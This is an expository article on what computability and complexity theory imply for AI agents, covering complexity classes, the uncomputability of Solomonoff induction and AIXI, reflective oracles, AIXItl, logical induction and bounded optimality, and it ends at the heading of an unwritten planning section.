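# Computational limits on artificial agents and which of them matter for safety

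## What do complexity and computability classes measure?

Computability theory and computational complexity theory are branches of computer science that study what computers cannot do. Computability theory identifies problems that no program can solve, however long it runs, while complexity theory studies how much time and memory programs need for the problems they can solve. Both apply to AI systems, which are programs running on physical machines. Researchers have used the two theories to argue that machines cannot reach human abilities, that nobody can predict or certify the behaviour of an advanced system, and, more hopefully, that a weak supervisor can check a much stronger machine. What these arguments can establish depends on what the theorems state, which is often narrower than it first sounds.

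The subject grew out of the mathematician David Hilbert's search in the 1920s for a mechanical procedure that would settle the truth of any mathematical statement. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists. When computers became common in the 1960s, researchers turned from whether a problem can be solved by a procedure to how fast that procedure can be. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this happened because almost every problem people want to solve is computable, so computability alone does little to distinguish the easy problems from the hopeless ones.

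### Problems that no program decides

The basic unit of both computability theory and complexity theory is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question asked of every possible input. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. A program decides the problem if it stops with the right answer on every instance, and the problem is undecidable if no program does.

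Proving something about all programs requires a definition of a program, and the standard one is Turing's. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, an unlimited tape divided into cells, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table specifies, for each state and each symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. Every other general definition of computation that mathematicians have proposed has turned out to be equivalent to this simple device, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts. Turing also built a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine as input and simulates that machine. That is why one computer can run any software, and why programs can operate on other programs.

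The halting problem is to determine, given a program and an input, whether the program ever stops. If some program H always answered correctly, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would loop. When given its own text, D would halt exactly when it loops forever, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist. Since everything in D except H is plainly possible, H cannot exist either. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

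The theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer for every program. Compilers and other checking tools can still analyse most of the programs that people write. Even for arbitrary programs, half of the halting problem is easy, because running a program that halts will eventually show that it does. If a program never halts, there may be no way to confirm it.

### Degrees of uncomputability

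Some undecidable problems are harder than others. Mathematicians compare them using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any instance of some fixed problem in a single step. In the definition for students in *The Polynomial Hierarchy* (Obiedkov, 2025), a machine writes its question on a special tape, enters a query state, and then moves to one of two states depending on the answer. Nobody can build an oracle for the halting problem, but we can ask which problems would become decidable with one. Some would remain undecidable. The same diagonal argument shows that a machine with a halting oracle cannot decide whether machines with halting oracles halt.

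The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers over the integers it takes to define them. Three classes are at the bottom of the hierarchy.

- Σ1 contains the problems whose "yes" cases have the form "there is a number k such that a computable test succeeds". Halting belongs here: there is a k such that the program stops within k steps.
- Π1 contains those of the form "for every k, the test succeeds". "This program never halts" is one, and so is "this equation has no whole-number solution".
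- Δ1, the overlap of the two, is exactly the decidable problems. If one program lists all the "yes" cases and another lists all the "no" cases, one need only run both and wait for the input to turn up.

Statements at the next level have two quantifiers. "This program halts on every input" is a Π2 statement, because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program stops. Σ2 statements have the quantifiers in the opposite order. Δ2, the overlap of Σ2 and Π2, contains exactly the problems that a machine with a halting oracle can decide.

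Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call the problems in Δ2 limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has done so. The halting problem is an example. A solver runs the given program for k steps, guesses "halts" if it has stopped and "never halts" if it has not, then increases k. The guess changes at most once and is correct from some point on, but however long it has been "never halts", that alone does not show it is final. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, because ordinary machines cannot approximate the answers to problems above Δ2 even in this weak sense.

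### Counting steps

For decidable problems, complexity theorists count the elementary steps a program takes as a function of n, the length of the input. They use the worst case, meaning the largest number of steps on any input of length n.

Length here means the number of symbols, so the length of a number is its number of digits. Finding the factors of x by trying every smaller number takes about x divisions, so each further digit multiplies the work by ten. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most five divisions per digit of the smaller number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses these two methods to introduce the field's central distinction, between polynomial growth (n, n², n³) and exponential growth (2ⁿ, 10ⁿ).

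On a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps finishes an input of length 50 in about a millisecond. At length 60 it takes just over a second, at length 80 two weeks, and at length 100 about 40,000 years. An algorithm that needs n³ steps handles an input of length 100 in a trillionth of a second. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a machine a thousand times faster adds only about ten to the input length that the exponential algorithm can handle in a given time, whereas it multiplies the length that the n³ algorithm can handle by ten.

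### The main classes

P is the class of decision problems that some program solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length. Examples include deciding whether two numbers share a common factor, which Euclid's method does, and deciding whether a group of candidates can all be paired with jobs they qualify for. Computer scientists commonly use P as a mathematical stand-in for "feasible", a convention that dates to Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in 1965.

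NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of truth values. The formula "(p or q) and not (p and q)" is satisfiable, and the assignment "p true, q false" proves it. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that guesses the proof correctly, and not for "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.

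coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", but there is no obvious short proof of a "yes".

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Its typical problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. In such a formula, each variable is governed by "for every" or "there is". "For every x there is a y such that x or y" is true, because setting y to true always satisfies it. "For every x there is a y such that for every z, (x or y) and z" is false, because z may be false. Such a formula can be read as a game in which one player picks values to make it true and the other picks values to make it false. The problem is then to decide whether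 the player trying to make it true can force a win. Many board games have this structure, which is why so many of them, in versions for boards of any size, have the same complexity. A program can explore the whole tree of moves and countermoves while storing only the current line of play.

EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. One is deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given position in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of the game. NEXP relates to EXP as NP does to P, and contains the problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a program can check in exponential time. An example is deciding whether a floor N tiles wide and N tiles long can be covered, given the number N, some types of square tile, rules about which types may lie side by side, and a tile fixed in one corner. For a floor of a million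 by a million tiles, N takes only seven digits to write, but the layout that would prove a "yes" has a trillion tiles.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. PSPACE contains NP because a program with polynomial memory can try the possible proofs of an NP problem one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. EXP contains PSPACE because a machine with B bits of memory has only about 2ᴮ configurations, so after exponentially many steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself.

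### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Comparing one problem with another makes the classes useful in practice. A reduction from X to Y is a fast procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Combining the reduction with a fast program for Y gives a fast program for X, so Y is at least as hard as X.

Some questions about logic can be restated as questions about drawings. Consider a formula made of clauses of three terms each, such as "(p or q or not r)", all joined by "and". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The corresponding drawing has a triangle for each clause, with its corners labeled with the three terms, and a line between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as p and "not p". The question becomes whether one can pick as many corners as there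 are clauses without picking two that a line connects. Such a choice must take one corner from each triangle and can't include a contradictory pair, so making the chosen terms true makes every clause true. Conversely, any assignment that makes every clause true gives such a choice.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. They described the run of a proof-checking machine in one large formula, with variables for what each cell of the tape holds at each moment. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proof passes the check. Richard Karp then used chains of reductions to show that 21 problems are NP-complete, including whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. That problem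 reduces easily to the travelling salesman problem, in which the trip must also stay within a given length limit. A polynomial-time program for any one of these problems would give polynomial-time programs for every problem in NP.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The firmest result about these classes is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In its usual form, if t₂(n) grows faster than t₁(n) multiplied by its own logarithm, then some problem is solvable in time t₂ but not in time t₁. The proof is the halting argument with a time limit. It uses a machine that takes a program as input, simulates it on the program's own text for t₁ steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within t₁ steps can agree with this machine on every input, since the two give opposite answers on that program's text.

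The time hierarchy theorem implies that P ≠ EXP. Every polynomial eventually falls below 2ⁿ, so every problem in P can be solved in time 2ⁿ, and strictly more problems can be solved in time 2 to the power n². EXP-complete problems such as n × n chess are therefore provably outside P. A version of the theorem for nondeterministic machines shows that NP ≠ NEXP.

Nobody has proved a comparable result for the classes between P and EXP. Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP and P ≠ PSPACE, but none of the three has been proved. In a December 2025 lecture on the many classes between P and PSPACE, Obiedkov asked whether any of them differ from one another, from P or from PSPACE, and answered each question with "Nobody knows." These questions are hard because the diagonal argument compares more of a resource with less of the same resource, and stops working when the comparison is between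 time and memory, or between finding a solution and checking one. Aaronson credits Hartmanis with observing that, because P and EXP differ, at least one of P ≠ NP, NP ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP must be true, though a proof of any one of them would be a major breakthrough.

| Class | A complete problem | Does that problem lie outside P? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NP | Satisfiability | Conjectured |
| coNP | Truth of a formula under every assignment | Conjectured |
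| PSPACE | Truth of quantified Boolean formulas | Conjectured |
| EXP | Chess on an n × n board | Proved |
| NEXP | Tiling an N × N floor | Proved |

Kurt Gödel saw why P versus NP matters before the question had its name. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only like n or n², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

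Even P ≠ NP would not be enough for many arguments about AI, because it concerns only worst cases. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. Average-case hardness is a much stronger property, which requires every fast algorithm to fail on a sizeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a code that is unbreakable for only one key in a billion is useless.

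The stronger assumption is usually that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) from x in polynomial time, but every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. A negligible chance is one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse polynomial in the input length n. Multiplying two large random primes is a familiar candidate. School arithmetic multiplies n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the fastest known classical method for recovering the factors takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. A large quantum computer could recover them in polynomial time using Peter Shor's algorithm, but other candidates have no known quantum attack.

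If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Given an output f(x) of a one-way function f, an input that produces it is short and easy to check, so P = NP would let a program find one efficiently. Nobody has shown the converse. NP-complete problems might have hard instances that nobody can efficiently generate together with their solutions. P ≠ NP would then hold, but cryptography that relies on one-way functions would fail.

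### What a class statement leaves out

Membership in P does not guarantee that a problem is feasible to solve in practice. A program that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps runs in polynomial time but would take too long to ever finish. A program that needs 2 to the power 0.000001n steps runs in exponential time but takes only two steps on an input of a million symbols. Such extreme cases are rare among the natural problems studied so far, where exponents and constant factors tend to be small, but no theorem guarantees that this pattern will hold.

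Worst-case complexity classes also don't measure how hard typical inputs are. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet solvers can handle many instances with millions of variables. The worst-case measure shows only that some instance of each length is hard for the program, not whether anyone will encounter it.

A problem that is hard to solve exactly may be easy to solve approximately. Suppose a road network needs guards at as few junctions as possible, with a guard on at least one end of every road. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. But a simple algorithm repeatedly picks a road that has no guard and posts guards at both ends, until every road has one. The picked roads share no junctions, and any solution needs a guard on each of them, so the algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. Many NP-complete problems have easy approximations of this sort, but others do not.

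Finally, statements about these classes do not apply to a single fixed input. Any one yes-or-no question is decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, and until Andrew Wiles proved it, nobody knew whether a program searching for a counterexample would ever halt. That question was nevertheless decidable the whole time. Similarly, the result about n × n chess concerns boards of growing size and implies nothing about the ordinary 8 × 8 game, which a large enough table would solve. An existing AI system is also a single fixed object, so a hardness theorem applies to it only as a member of some family of inputs or systems.

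### Four kinds of limit

Arguments that AI "cannot" do something often conflate claims of very different strength. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments about language models by the kind of limit they invoke, and four of its categories have precise counterparts in theoretical computer science.

A task is *uncomputable* if no program can perform it, even with unlimited time and memory. The halting problem is an example. A task is *intractable* if some program can perform it, but none can do so in a feasible amount of time. If feasible means polynomial time, n × n chess has been proved intractable, and satisfiability is conjectured to be.

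A task is *unlearnable* if a fast program for it exists but no feasible procedure finds that program from a feasible amount of data. Cryptography provides examples. Given a one-way function, one can construct functions that anyone with a secret key can compute quickly. An observer without the key cannot predict the next output better than by guessing, no matter how many input-output pairs he has time to study.

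The last kind of limit applies to a particular architecture. A task is *not representable* by an architecture if no setting of its adjustable parameters performs the task. Guerzhoy's example is the n-gram model, an early kind of language model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. It cannot add two arbitrary integers, because long enough numbers don't fit in that fixed span. Addition is one of the easiest problems in P, so this is a limit of the n-gram design, not of computers in general, and a different design can avoid it.

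Guerzhoy adds a fifth category for the claim that human language is not a computational process at all, which he calls a category error argument and which is hard to state formally. His more useful finding is that many objections in the other four categories sound like claims about what a language model could ever compute or represent but, stated precisely, are claims about learning. For example, he reads Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world as a claim about whether training on text would produce one, since a large enough network could in principle encode it.

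## Can an ideal learning agent be computed?

If many disputes about language models are about learning, it helps to know what the best possible learner would do and whether any program could do it. Ray Solomonoff described such a learner for prediction in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to AIXI, an agent that both predicts and acts. No program can carry out either ideal exactly. Some uncomputable ideals can be approximated, but others cannot. Several researchers have proposed weaker ideals that a program could meet.

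### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of bits, one at a time, and must give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every possible program, drops those whose output contradicts the bits seen so far, and lets the rest vote on the next bit, with more weight for shorter programs. The weights come from a formula known as the Solomonoff prior:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

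Here x is the string of bits seen so far and |p| is the length of program p in bits. (A program that only adds unread bits to the end of another does not count separately.) Fair coin flips produce a given program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so M(x) is the probability that a universal machine running a random program prints output starting with x. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

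Suppose the first thousand bits of the sequence are 0101... A program that prints "01" forever might take 20 bits, which gives it a weight of about one in a million. A program that prints "01" five hundred times and then switches to all 1s fits the data equally well, but it must also contain the number 500 and the second rule. If that takes 40 bits, its weight is a million times smaller, so the vote heavily favors 0 as the next bit.

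The method deserves to be called ideal because of a property called dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ, there is a constant w greater than zero such that M(x) ≥ w × μ(x) for every string x. If μ produces the data, M never gives the data a probability much lower than the true one, so it cannot keep predicting badly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the method's errors. If a predictor that already knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff's method, which starts without knowing μ, makes about E errors plus a number that grows only like the square root of E.

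### Why no program predicts every computable sequence

The argument is a version of the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Given any computable predictor of bits, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the sequence so far. If it gives a 1 more than a 50% chance, we make the next bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit more than a 50% chance. The sequence is computable because generating it only requires running the predictor. Every computable predictor therefore does no better than a coin flip on some computable sequence.

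Solomonoff's method succeeds on all of them, so it can't be computable. If M were computable, one could build this sequence against M itself, and M would give its first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But dominance keeps that probability above a fixed constant w for every t, which is impossible once 2^(−t) falls below w.

Generating the sequence this way takes more computation than the predictor uses, because each new bit requires running the predictor. The argument therefore does not rule out a program that predicts well whenever the source of the data is much simpler or faster than the program. Most computable substitutes for Solomonoff induction and AIXI rely on this difference in simplicity or speed.

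A program can nevertheless approximate M by running all other programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total for each program p whose output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below it still is. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals. The ratio may move up or down as the totals grow, but it settles on the right value, so predictions with M are limit computable.

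A small change to the definition of M can make it no longer limit computable. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so M reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. One could exclude those programs, but "this program never stops printing" is a Π2 statement (for every k there is a time by which it has printed k bits), and Leike and Hutter proved that, for at least some universal machines, the resulting prior is not limit computable. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to one, which keeps the prior limit computable.

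### AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it weights them as Solomonoff's method does, so that environments with short descriptions count for more. The resulting mixture is

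ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all such environments ν

where a percept is an observation together with a reward, and w(ν) is 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI then plans by looking ahead through every possible future, averaging over the percepts that might come and picking the best action at each of its own moves. Usually later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so that the total stays finite even if the agent runs forever. This is called discounting.

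No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and gives the maximum reward forever after the first deviation. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some weight w in the mixture. As AIXI followed its own policy and received no reward, its estimate of its future reward would fall towards zero. But the environment's weight would never fall below w, so the expected value of deviating would always be at least w. AIXI would eventually choose an action with a lower expected value than deviating, which contradicts its definition.

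Seemingly minor details determine how far AIXI lies above the computable level. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives the placements shown in the table. Δ3, the level above Δ2, contains what a machine could decide with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have halting oracles. Δ4 is the next level up. "Within ε" means that the agent's expected reward is never more than a chosen small amount ε below the best possible.

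| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounting | in Δ4, Π2-hard | in Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | in Δ3, Σ1-hard | in Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value, either horizon | in Δ3, Σ1-hard | in Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Agent that knows the true environment | in Δ2 | computable |

The first row gives Hutter's original definition. That version is Π2-hard, and no Π2-hard problem is in Δ2, so it is not limit computable. The hardness results hold for universal machines that Leike and Hutter constructed for the purpose, and they might not hold for other machines.

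Ties between actions account for one level of the difficulty. Suppose the agent can calculate the value of each action to as many decimal places as it likes. If going left is worth 0.7 and going right 0.6, it soon finds that left is better. If both are worth exactly 0.7, it can never confirm the tie, because a later decimal place might reveal a difference. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε avoids the problem by calculating each value to within ε/2 and taking the action that looks best. The tolerance may shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

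The iterative definition of value adds another level. AIXI's world can end, because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. The iterative definition calculates the expected reward over the first m steps, counting only futures that last that long, and then lets m go to infinity. This excludes all rewards from futures that end, however large, so the agent in effect assumes that it will survive forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and lets the world continue with no further rewards. The iterative agent chooses the second action.

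The recursive definition counts each reward according to the probability of reaching it, whatever happens afterwards. An agent using it would take the 1. Because rewards are never negative, the total can only grow as one looks further ahead, so a program can approximate it from below. An agent that uses the recursive definition and tolerates a loss of ε is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. The table's lower bound for the exactly optimal recursive agent is only Σ1-hardness. Some Σ1-hard problems, such as halting, are limit computable (in Δ2), so the table leaves open whether exact recursive AIXI is too.

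In the last row, the agent knows its environment, which never ends. A program can plan to within ε of the optimum if the discounting is also computable, though it may be far too slow to be practical. AIXI cannot be computed because it must learn about every possible environment at once.

Limit computability also does not make an agent practical. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter notes that the approximation to AIXI converges too slowly to be of direct practical use.

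### Agents that meet their own kind

Solomonoff's method and AIXI have guarantees only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is therefore in an environment that its hypotheses leave out. Computable agents have a similar problem. If each player runs the other's program to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes.

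Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes' rule in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player to start by assigning at least some probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. Theorists therefore want a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For a long time they knew only small examples. One of them, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains only the strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until someone defects, and then always defect.

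Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around the problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output α with a probability above p?", where T can use random bits and consult the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer randomly if the probability is exactly p. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers distribute the probability that it never halts among the possible outputs.

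The diagonal argument fails because the oracle is sometimes allowed to answer at random. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output α with a probability above one half, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs α with a probability of exactly one half, which is the only case where random answers are allowed.

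An agent can also use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, even when they are tied. It writes a program that outputs α with probability ½ × (value of α − value of β + 1), then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but either choice is equally good. So an agent with a reflective oracle can play a best response to other agents with the same oracle and still belong to the class of agents they consider possible. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so this whole class of strategies is no higher than Δ2.

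The 2016 paper covered players who don't know which game they are in and who explore by Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024; online August 2025) supplied what was missing for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It constructed the class of strategies explicitly and proved that purely Bayesian players, in a known game repeated forever, come to play close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care little about the future end up choosing almost at random, although Bayes' rule does not require them to randomise.

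Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that adding a small random amount to each payoff means that two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players stop randomising and do not learn to predict each other. This result does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' class of games, which contains only countably many games and does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's answers also shift the players' estimates enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

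The same paper applies the method to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy was among those it considered possible, but did not give a class of policies for which this is true. The policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

The assumption that all players share one oracle is doubtful. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can return different answers about the same program. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems harmless for an agent that is only predicting itself.

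### AIXItl

Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, competes only with programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. The basic idea in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* is to run all of these programs and use the best output. Recognising the best output is difficult because the value AIXI would assign to it is uncomputable.

Hutter's solution requires each program to output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. Before it starts, AIXItl checks whether each string of a chosen length P is a valid proof that some program never overestimates this reward, and keeps only the programs with such proofs. In each cycle, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl is then at least as good, measured by these provable estimates, as any program within the limits that has a proof of length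 P or less.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. For l = 100, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, a cycle would take 40,000 years if each program ran for one step, and 40 billion years if each ran for a million. Almost no program of interest is as short as 100 bits, which is about a dozen typed characters. The preparation takes even longer, on the order of P² × 2^P steps, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the preparation would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

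AIXItl also gives up some generality. It excludes even programs that act very well if the proof that their estimates are safe is too long or doesn't exist. The programs must also be able to take over from one another in the middle of a task, which Hutter compares to continuing another player's game of chess.

Hutter's code-breaking example shows how counting computation steps changes the difficulty of a problem. Breaking RSA encryption is easy for AIXI, because a very short program can factor the large number the code relies on and decrypt the message, and AIXI ignores how long that program runs. AIXItl would have to find the factors at some point, and no practical amount of preparation would be enough. Hutter is right that he has "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", but most of the difficulty lies in those questions.

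### Logical induction

AIXI and AIXItl deal with uncertainty about the world. A reasoner with limited time is also uncertain about mathematics, including what a program it can read will eventually print. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

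*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. Each trader is a program that computes its trades for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n.

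A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings or losses are possible if they occur under some assignment of true and false that is consistent, by the rules of propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, points out that the choice of polynomial time is not essential.

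Under this condition, the price of shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 20 cents, a trader could sell one for each new n and earn about 10 cents a share on average. Similarly, if a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner comes to expect this of later outputs before it has time to compute them. In the limit, its probabilities are also logically consistent.

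Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm and proved that it meets the criterion. It lists all polynomial-time traders and combines them into one large trader, giving each a limited budget and less weight to those further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one could too. On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the large trader never gains more than a dollar in total, so no trader exploits the market.

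The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, going through all possible lists of prices and testing each one against every assignment of true and false to the statements being traded. With 100 statements, testing a single list can mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. The existence proof shows that the search ends but puts no useful limit on how long it takes. So the reasoner is not limited to polynomial time, even though the traders it withstands are.

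Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so the probabilities the algorithm assigns on any particular day could be bad. The algorithm is also not an agent, because it makes no decisions, not even about which statements are worth thinking about.

### Bounded optimality

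AIXItl and the logical induction algorithm both match a whole class of limited rivals by using far more computation than any one of them. The diagonal argument suggests that this is hard to avoid, since a program that does well against everything as powerful as itself would have to do well against an opponent built to defeat it. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a less ambitious standard in 1995, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. In symbols, for a machine M and an environment E,

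best program = the p among all programs that fit on M with the highest V(p, M, E)

where V is the expected score of the agent that results from running p on M in E. The score depends on when the agent acts as well as on what it does. A chess program that finds the perfect move after a century loses to one that finds a decent move in a minute. A best program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

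Russell and Subramanian argued that bounded optimality is what people want from an AI system, and that AI research could be defined as the study of it. They also showed that for one class of simple designs, the best configuration can be found efficiently. For harder cases they defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently complex versions of the task as the best program does on the original machine. Complexity theorists likewise ignore constant factors when they count steps.

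Bounded optimality is not universal, because the program is optimal only for one machine and one kind of environment, which somebody must specify in advance. The definition also gives no method for finding the program, and a machine with room for 1,000 bits of program has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. AIXItl does its search as part of its own running time, whereas the designer of a bounded-optimal agent has to do the search.

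### Learning guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has argued since 2018 that a theory of agents should come with guarantees about learning, and that a feasible algorithm should be able to meet them. She calls this the learning-theoretic agenda. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward it could have collected if it had known its environment from the start. A class of environments is learnable if a single agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time in every environment in the class. Kosoy also requires that the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially.

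AIXI fails this test even without the limit on time. Leike and Hutter note that it explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior, so its performance need not approach the best possible. They describe a limit-computable agent that explores more and approaches optimal performance on average over time. But this standard, known as weak asymptotic optimality, compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has already done irreparable damage still counts as optimal if it can do no better from there.

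Regret includes the loss from such damage, which no agent can avoid in every computable environment. For example, two worlds might look the same and each have two levers, with the left lever ruining everything permanently in one world and the right lever doing so in the other. If the agent has to pull a lever, no policy has low regret in both worlds. A learnable class of environments has to exclude such traps or give the agent some warning of them.

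Kosoy has also worked on agents that are smaller than their environment. In infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows. It can then hold a true belief about part of a world too complex for it to model completely, including a world that contains other agents like itself.

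To get these guarantees, a feasible learner has to assume that its world belongs to a much narrower class than the set of all computable worlds, which Solomonoff's method and AIXI consider. The real world may fall outside a class that is too narrow, and there may be no fast algorithm for learning one that is too broad.

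## How hard is planning when the world is already known?

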